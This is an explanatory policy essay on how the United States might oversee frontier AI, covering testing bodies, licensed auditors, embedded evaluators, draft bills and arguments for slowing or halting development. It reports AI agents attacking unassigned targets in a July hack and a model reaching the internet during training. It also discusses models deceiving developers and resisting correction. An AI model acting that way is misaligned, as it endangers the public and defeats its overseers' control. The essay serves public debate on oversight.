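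In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes an AI body that would choose a set of benchmarks. Any organisation whose model scored highly enough would count as a "Frontier Lab", whether the model was open or closed and whatever country it came from. At first, these labs would voluntarily share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. With help from federal agencies and national laboratories, the body would test the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

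Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter at first, and dropping those that models have outgrown. Updating this often is an advantage. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it will grow about 1.6-fold between quarterly updates and almost sixfold between yearly ones. But developers would initially help design the tests, and a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests eventually.

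The proposal was popular with other technology executives, including Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was an exception, and reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, to put the new body under the SEC.

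Kahn explains that the SEC, the securities regulator, would oversee tests for biological weapons because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. But its staff are experts in finance and would probably struggle to notice a weak test.

FINRA also enforces statutes that Congress has built up over nearly a century, and Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that federal courts have tied its legitimacy narrowly to the SEC's supervision. No comparable federal law exists for AI. Until Congress passes one, an AI version of FINRA would enforce standards that its own members had helped to write.

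### FINRA's record

Even with the SEC's backing, FINRA has many critics. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which warns investors. FINRA labeled no firms in the first year it had this power, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it, judging by public records of client complaints, regulatory trouble and links to brokers from expelled firms. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA could adequately police brokers.

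These critics aren't neutral, since SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits. Their complaints also don't show how brokers would have behaved without FINRA. Brad Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he used to run FINRA's enforcement. He says its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars occasionally than to comply properly. AI developers may have billions of dollars at stake in a release, so fines of that size would hardly affect them. Being kept off the American market would affect them, but Hassabis's body couldn't block a model during the voluntary stage. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system, but wants a precise plan for making it mandatory.

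Industry funding creates a more basic conflict of interest. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to the one in credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA tries to manage the conflict by requiring public representatives to outnumber industry representatives on its board. But the public members can develop conflicts of interest too, and the board's priorities may gradually shift.

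Nguyen and colleagues would use different sources of money for different jobs. Only non-industry money would pay for defining "safe," while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND, which has long experience of classified research, could work with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a threat that brokerage inspectors have never faced to the same degree.

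The comparison between FINRA and credit rating agencies is imperfect because a bank that disliked its rating could try another agency, while a brokerage can't switch to a more lenient examiner. Letting firms choose their examiner may do more damage than having them pay for one, and it is the main danger when private auditors compete.

### Licensed auditors in competition

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government decides what result it wants and licenses private organisations to achieve it. Each developer must hire one of these organisations, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. Amodei mentions this as an alternative to evaluations by a government agency. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that lawmakers will fail if they try to write perfect, fixed rules.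 Competing auditors can keep improving their tests, and the government can revoke an auditor's licence if its work is poor.

Two states are trying parts of this. California will soon start designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks. Illinois will require developers to have an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. A proposal in the Massachusetts senate would require evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI, for instance, has planned releases only about a month apart, so a yearly audit could mostly cover models that the company had already replaced.

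A compliance audit is also limited in scope. ARI distinguishes between checking that a company follows its safety framework and checking that the framework is good enough. An auditor who did only the first could correctly report that a company had fully complied with a weak framework.

It matters who picks the auditor. Suppose a model has a serious hidden flaw, which one of the three licensed auditors would find 90% of the time, another 70% and the last 40%.

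| How the auditor is chosen | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
|---|---|
| The government assigns one at random | about 67% |
| The developer picks the least demanding | 40% |
| The developer picks the least demanding, and the government assigns one of the other two at random | 88% |

The stricter auditors would also lose customers under the second arrangement and might relax their standards to win them back. As with a developer's layers of safeguards, the 88% figure holds only if the two auditors miss things for different reasons.

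Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping", and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially in high-stakes cases. Under ARI's more elaborate plan, government examiners would do all the work at first, because ARI thinks no healthy market of AI auditors exists yet. Private auditors would join them in a particular field, such as cyberattacks, once the regulator certified that there were enough good ones. Eventually each developer would choose one auditor per field and the government would assign another. Developers would pay their fees through a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could depend too heavily on one developer for income, and auditors would have to rotate.

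ARI borrows part of this from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Congress created the board in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. ARI would always leave some examinations to government staff, so that they could repeat an auditor's work and judge its quality. This makes the auditors more trustworthy, but the government would still have to hire its own experts even if it licensed auditors.

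### A new agency to pay down "regulatory debt"

Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart think all these plans only patch a system that needs rebuilding. They borrow the idea of technical debt from software, where engineers in a hurry take shortcuts that make each new feature harder to build, until the team has to stop and rewrite the foundations. A government builds up regulatory debt in the same way when it applies laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing ones that suit a new technology.

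Privacy is their main example. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed that people should be able to see and correct records about themselves, and that organisations should use data only for the purpose they collected it for. Congress put these principles into law the next year, but only for federal agencies. Later privacy laws were narrow. Congress passed one to protect video rental records because a reporter had obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history. When companies began to collect data on the internet, the Federal Trade Commission had to rely on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. AI developers now train models on data from these markets and reach customers through the search engines, browsers and app stores of a few large companies.

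A law that covers only frontier models addresses none of this. Ramzanali and Lenhart therefore want Congress to set up an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. Its competition role responds to a common worry about the other designs. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. An agency responsible for both safety and competition would at least have to consider that disadvantage.

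Such a broad law would probably take longer to pass. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft on subjects from AI research funding to classroom curricula. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that narrower rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary today. Congress could pass those rules first and assign them to an agency that it could expand later.

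### Anthropic's draft bill

The details of a blocking power can matter more than the design around it. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

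Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other federal department could order a suspension. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

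The draft bill angered many supporters of AI regulation, and Mowshowitz collected their objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was among the milder critics and called the bill "pretty reasonable". But he noted that evaluators wouldn't need a government licence, and expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, another policy expert, thought the bill would leave people less protected than they are now. It appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model. Federal officials could suspend one only by showing that nothing less would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer.

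In its June framework, Anthropic said that Congress shouldn't override state law without a federal system at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, cited that standard and thought the draft fell short of it. He also thought the draft was weaker in places than existing state laws.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft bill didn't include everything the company wanted in law. He promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He said the thresholds for deaths and damage came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He said a judge was needed because the power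 to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it, but he agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and Mowshowitz agreed that this was a big improvement.

Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse of emergency powers. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Bullock acknowledges that a president who disliked a company could misuse such powers against it. But Anthropic also earns money from the models that these powers would stop, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the draft.

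Mowshowitz thinks officials must be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible. But going to a judge needn't take long. Under American workplace safety law, which Cimino used as a comparison, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The bigger obstacle is what the government has to prove. The July 2026 hack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face fell below the draft's thresholds, so a judge could have halted the model only if officials had shown that something far worse was about to happen.

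ARI proposes a compromise in which an emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If officials stopped a harmless model and let the order lapse, the company would lose about three days of business. The developer of a dangerous model might release the weights for anyone to download if officials had to wait for permission to stop it.

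### Evaluators inside the companies

Anyone with the power to block a release needs to know what is happening inside the developer, and two companies have voluntarily started giving outsiders access. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving six people from METR this kind of access, and compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

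OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Even a narrow right to redact can let a developer remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its conclusions, including that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is better than hearing only from Anthropic, but readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

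Unlike a bank's government examiners, METR needs the company's continuing consent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers sign multi-year agreements covering both funding and access, including access to unreleased models, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. Examiners need access to unreleased models to catch problems like the one in September, when an OpenAI model got onto the internet during training and a review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late.

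### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed any of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, had gone furthest in combining private auditors with a government power to block. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier who could see unredacted records at any time (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order suspending the model's development, release or internal use (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

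The bill doesn't require approval before every release. ARI objects that developers, who have a strong incentive to release a high-risk model, would still make the initial decision by weighing its costs and benefits. The other main dispute is about state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

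That part has since changed. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan released an outline that would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

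Other proposals would put the power to stop a model elsewhere. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown if an AI system caused certain catastrophes. Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent auditors to verify before a release that the developer has met federal safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Senate Republican leader John Thune has also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and fellow Republican Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

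Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, but most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so they will need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found, in a comparison that runs to June 2026, that the strictest state bills on frontier AI have failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do have become law.

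## The case for slowing AI development

An agency that can block a release needs time to examine each model, and the faster models improve, the less time it has. Some people therefore want developers to pace the frontier, which means slowing capability gains without halting them so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked companies that same month to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had treated whether the whole field should slow down as a question that safety research could help answer.

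The argument has five premises:

1. AI progress is speeding up.
2. Safety work and institutions can't speed up as much.
3. The resulting gap could allow severe harm.
4. People would use the extra time well.
5. Developers and governments can coordinate a slowdown and check that everyone keeps to it.

Safety work could fall behind steady progress too, so the argument doesn't strictly need acceleration. But acceleration makes it much more urgent.

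### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and held about 15 staff interviews. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

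METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause Anthropic's speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it considers that number very uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, and would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

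METR also gives reasons why its estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates, saying in informal polls that the company's newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Suppose AI made four-fifths of a researcher's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. The researcher would finish only 3.75 times as fast, because the unchanged fifth would take up most of the remaining time. They might then have to wait for computing power to run an experiment.

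Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

OpenAI has published more about how its staff use AI than about how that use affects its models. In November, its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

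The capabilities of OpenAI's models have sped up much less. On OpenAI's internal version of the same index, the frontier models it tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The research group Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since September 2024 for the best public models. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but some of that difference could come from the different versions of the index.

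Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked its models on 92 tests. After 1 April 2026, its index rose by 0.118 points per month, compared with 0.091 before, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). This increase of about 30% wasn't statistically significant. About 88% of code changes still needed a person's input.

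| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measured | METR, using company data | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Comparison | Since October 2025, against earlier | Since August 2025, against Epoch AI's trend for public models | Since April 2026, against earlier |
| Growth of the capability index | 1.9 times as fast | About 1.2 times as fast | About 1.3 times as fast, possibly by chance |

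These results are more compatible than the headlines suggest. Google DeepMind couldn't yet distinguish a modest speed-up from noise, which doesn't show that its speed was unchanged. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI helping to improve AI was driving the recent leap in the company's models' capabilities, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

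AI progress has probably accelerated at Anthropic, but the size of any acceleration across the industry is much less certain. Much of the evidence for acceleration at Anthropic comes from models that the company hasn't released. When METR added the newest of these, the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. Epoch AI's index for public models, however, has risen in a straight line since September 2024.

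METR saw no strong sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because it changed its mind several times during the assessment.

### Whether safety work can speed up too

If AI can speed up capabilities research, it should also help with safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. If safety and capabilities research both doubled in speed, the balance between them would stay the same.

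Safety research may not keep pace with AI capabilities, even with AI's help. AI helps most when someone can quickly check its answers, which isn't possible for many safety questions. A programmer can run a test to see whether new code works, but nobody has an equally good test for whether a model would deceive its developer once it had more power. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't assume safety will keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Pachocki thinks no developer has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

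Companies can also put more people on safety work. The time that OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers. This figure measures effort, and nobody knows how much safer the models became as a result.

Institutions have less room to speed up. AI can help a legislature's staff draft a bill or summarise thousands of comments, but members still need time to hold hearings, negotiate and vote. Some of that time is there to let the people affected object.

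### The harm that a gap could allow

Amodei's main example is the July hack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. He thinks that agents with similar motives but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, or between about March and September 2027, a group of such agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

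One objection is that the real incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Developers have also strengthened their controls since then, and better AI helps defenders find weaknesses. Amodei replies that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but milder incidents, so fixing one company's systems isn't enough.

The incident is good evidence that AI agents can attack targets nobody assigned to them. It is much weaker evidence about when agents could do this on a vast scale, and Amodei presents his dates as a worry and gives no calculation for them. But someone who thinks his dates are off by several years could still support preparing now, especially if the safeguards take a long time to build.

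### What developers would do with the time

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of more advanced AI. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

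Today's models show some of the behaviour that worries researchers, so researchers can already study it. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent that time on alignment. Slowing development would also give the public more time to decide how it wants AI used.

OpenAI's experience shows how developers might use the time gained by slowing down. Between 20 July and 6 August 2026, while OpenAI was responding to the hack, most of the computing power it used for one kind of experiment on its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements.

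In the week after OpenAI tightened security around Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for Astra in the work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%, but researchers used 17.2% more on other models. This increase offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%.

A slowdown that covers one model may mostly shift work to another. Governments or companies would have to decide what happens to the freed computing power. They could, for example, require developers to use part of it for safety research. Otherwise, developers could stockpile chips and ideas during the slowdown and advance unusually quickly when it ended, losing some of the time gained.

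### Amodei's plan and his five principles for a law

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** They would check whether each frontier developer keeps its commitments.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
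3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, so METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed doesn't show that the company broke a promise to slow down. METR's assessment also began a month before the essay appeared, and most of the acceleration it measured had already happened.

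In November, Amodei (2026) moved from this plan to an outline for legislation with five principles, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and it would pace frontier progress more generally. The first three principles resemble rules that states and members of Congress have already adopted or proposed, but a legal limit on speed would be new.

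In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which helps build still better AI. At Anthropic, people still direct this work and use AI mostly as an assistant. In *full* recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and train its successor without people, and the successor would do the same.

This could greatly shorten the time between generations. If an AI system took eight months to build its successor, and each later generation took half as long as the one before, four generations would take 15 months (8 + 4 + 2 + 1) instead of 32, and the total would never reach 16 months however many followed. At that pace, an outside examiner who needed two months to assess a model would fall behind by the fourth generation. In practice, limited computing power and slow experiments would probably prevent such regular halving.

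To limit the speed of AI development, a government needs a way to measure it. It could limit how fast a model's benchmark scores rise, but a developer might then avoid running the tests. It could instead require people to approve important research decisions, though busy staff might approve changes they had hardly read. OpenAI wants the law to make developers track and report signs of recursive self-improvement, which would at least help governments find out which measures are useful. Representative Ro Khanna went further, announcing in September that he would propose a ban on self-improving AI.

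Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's outline but doubts that it would be easy to enforce. A company trying to evade a risk-reporting rule could write a report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already has a framework for complying with California's SB 53 and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. Embedded evaluators could help expose such evasion, but he thinks developers have given them less access than the term "employee-like" suggests.

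Amodei's November outline also protects state law more than the draft bill Anthropic showed lawmakers in October. He now wants a federal law to set mainly a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

### How much slowing would be enough

Suppose that, at the current pace, AI will be able to find and exploit flaws in hospital computer systems in eight months, but engineers need 12 months to repair the systems. Without a slowdown, hospitals would be exposed for four months.

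If all developers slow down immediately, they have to spread eight months of progress over 12 months, so they can move at two-thirds of their current speed. If they wait, they have to slow down more sharply later.

| When developers start to slow | Progress remaining, at the old speed | Time until the repairs are finished | Speed they can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 8 months | 12 months | 67% |
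| After 2 months | 6 months | 10 months | 60% |
| After 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 50% |
| After 6 months | 2 months | 6 months | 33% |

After eight months, slowing down is no longer enough, because the capability already exists. For the remaining four months, developers would have to keep the model from everyone who might misuse it.

Acceleration also changes how much developers would need to slow down. If progress suddenly doubled in speed, the capability would arrive in four months instead of eight, and developers would have to slow to a third of the new speed. If AI also made the repairs 1.5 times faster, engineers would finish them in eight months, and slowing to half the new speed would be enough.

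If only the leading developer slows down, it can delay a capability by no more than its lead over the next company. A rival that is two months behind and keeps its speed will have the capability after 10 months. Hospitals will still be exposed for two months, and the leader will have lost its position. If the closest rival is level with the leader, the slowdown gains no time. If the rival is four months behind, hospitals will be safe just in time.

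The real delay could be a little longer, because rivals often learn by copying the leader, or shorter, if the leader's customers and best researchers moved to a faster company. Either way, the leading American developers are close competitors, so one of them acting alone would probably gain little time.

The example also assumes that everyone knows how long the repairs will take. This is reasonable for replacing hospital software, but nobody knows whether making a very advanced AI system reliably safe will take one year or 20, so a slowdown with a fixed end date might finish too early.

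### Antitrust law and the fear of a cartel

Leading companies that agree to improve their products more slowly look a lot like a cartel. Customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for existing ones. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics could take this as an admission that coordination would protect the companies already ahead. Anthropic was also preparing to go public when he proposed it.

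American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky even if the companies mean well. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence, because companies can't justify an agreement to limit competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. If AI developers agreed on when to release their models, a court could reject their safety defence for the same reason.

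AI companies have some options that carry less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down together. Each company can slow down by itself, and companies can generally lobby together for a law that slows them all. Sharing a method for detecting deception is probably less risky than agreeing on a release schedule. Congress could also exempt particular safety agreements from antitrust law, ideally on the condition that a government official is present and the companies don't discuss prices.

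A legal speed limit would deal with the antitrust problem better than a private agreement, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also be less likely to favour the leaders, provided it applied only to the most advanced models, because smaller companies could then keep catching up until they reached the frontier. The cartel objection is much stronger if the law also slows companies that are still behind or requires paperwork that only a large company can afford.

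People who want stricter rules object that companies are choosing their own speed. OpenAI published its chief scientist's warning three days after it released GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Kavukcuoglu has since described being at the frontier as "priority zero". Amodei wants a law because he doesn't think anyone should fully trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Until there is one, each company can support a slowdown in principle while waiting for the others to slow down first.

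### China and the positions of the two governments

Many opponents of a slowdown worry that the United States would lose its lead to China. Amodei shares this concern and wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. He thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the lead is even larger than Amodei does.

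How long American developers can safely delay depends on the size of their lead, as the hospital example suggests. AISI found that open Chinese models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months at cyberattacks. If the national lead is about the same, American developers could delay by a few months without losing it. To take the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, they would need either Chinese cooperation or export controls that slowed China considerably.

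Whether the two countries would cooperate depends on what their governments fear most. If each thinks that the first country to build superior AI will dominate the other, it has a reason to keep going whatever the other does. If each thinks that an AI system out of control would harm both countries, no matter who built it, it may be willing to slow down if the other does too. The main problem then is checking that the other country has slowed down, because satellites can find large data centres but can't show whether engineers inside are training a more capable model or serving ordinary customers.

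The US government doesn't support a slowdown. Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for one, as did Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The administration has instead encouraged companies to regulate themselves (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). It also runs a voluntary process for giving the government access to models before release, which Google used for Gemini 4 Argon (Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*). Around a state visit in September, however, the White House announced measures with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation.

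China's government has called for international rules for longer. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 gives equal weight to development and safety and says that AI should always remain under human control. But it doesn't propose slower progress, and it objects to countries using technological barriers to hold back other countries' AI. China sees American chip controls as such a barrier, so the two parts of Amodei's China policy conflict. The controls would give the United States more time to slow down safely, but they would make China less willing to slow down with it.

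A hotline between two governments is much easier to agree on than a limit on the speed of AI development, since neither country has to give anything up. It could still be useful if an AI agent attacked systems in both countries and each government had to work out quickly whether the other was responsible.

### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a slowdown would only delay a disaster. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on AI risk since the 2000s. They want governments to agree by treaty to stop development towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and to monitor the large collections of chips needed to build it.

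Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose precisely what goals the systems end up with. A system may behave as intended in training because doing so serves some other goal. If it is much more capable than people, it could pursue that goal against their wishes, and they couldn't switch it off or correct it. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure with superintelligence would kill everyone.

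On this view, developers don't know how to make the repair, so they can't simply schedule 12 months for it. Slowing to two-thirds of full speed would therefore delay the same danger only a little. Mowshowitz is also pessimistic, and expects that rapid, full recursive self-improvement would probably kill everyone.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that stopping could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of great benefits, and that careful developers can make AI safe. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI could speed up medicine that much, a long halt would lead to many preventable deaths.

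The concern about authoritarian states is a reason against stopping alone, but not against a treaty that every relevant country obeyed. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone. The answer would show whether Amodei mainly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about international politics or about how hard it is to make AI safe.

A worldwide halt would also be harder to maintain than a temporary slowdown. As algorithms improved, a dangerous model would need fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller computing centres. If safety research went slowly, governments would need to continue these inspections for decades, and a single country that left could undo the agreement.

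Any halt also needs a condition for ending it. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Amodei instead gives a condition for starting a halt, which is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out in time.

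## How fast institutions adapted to earlier technologies

How long a slowdown of AI would have to last depends on how quickly institutions can respond, and earlier technologies provide some evidence about this. Each of the four positions implies something different about what that evidence should look like:

- If gradual adaptation works, people should have made dangerous machines safer through practice and existing law before a special statute arrived, and early statutes should often have missed their target.
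- If proportionate rules work, agencies should have kept revising their rules as they and the companies learned more.
- If outside examiners are necessary, harm should have fallen sharply once independent inspectors could stop an unsafe machine from operating.
- If developers need to slow down, governments should usually have taken years to respond, far longer than the few months in which AI capabilities now spread.

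The last of these is the easiest to check, because researchers have measured how long some agencies take to write a rule.

### Nearly eight years for a workplace safety standard

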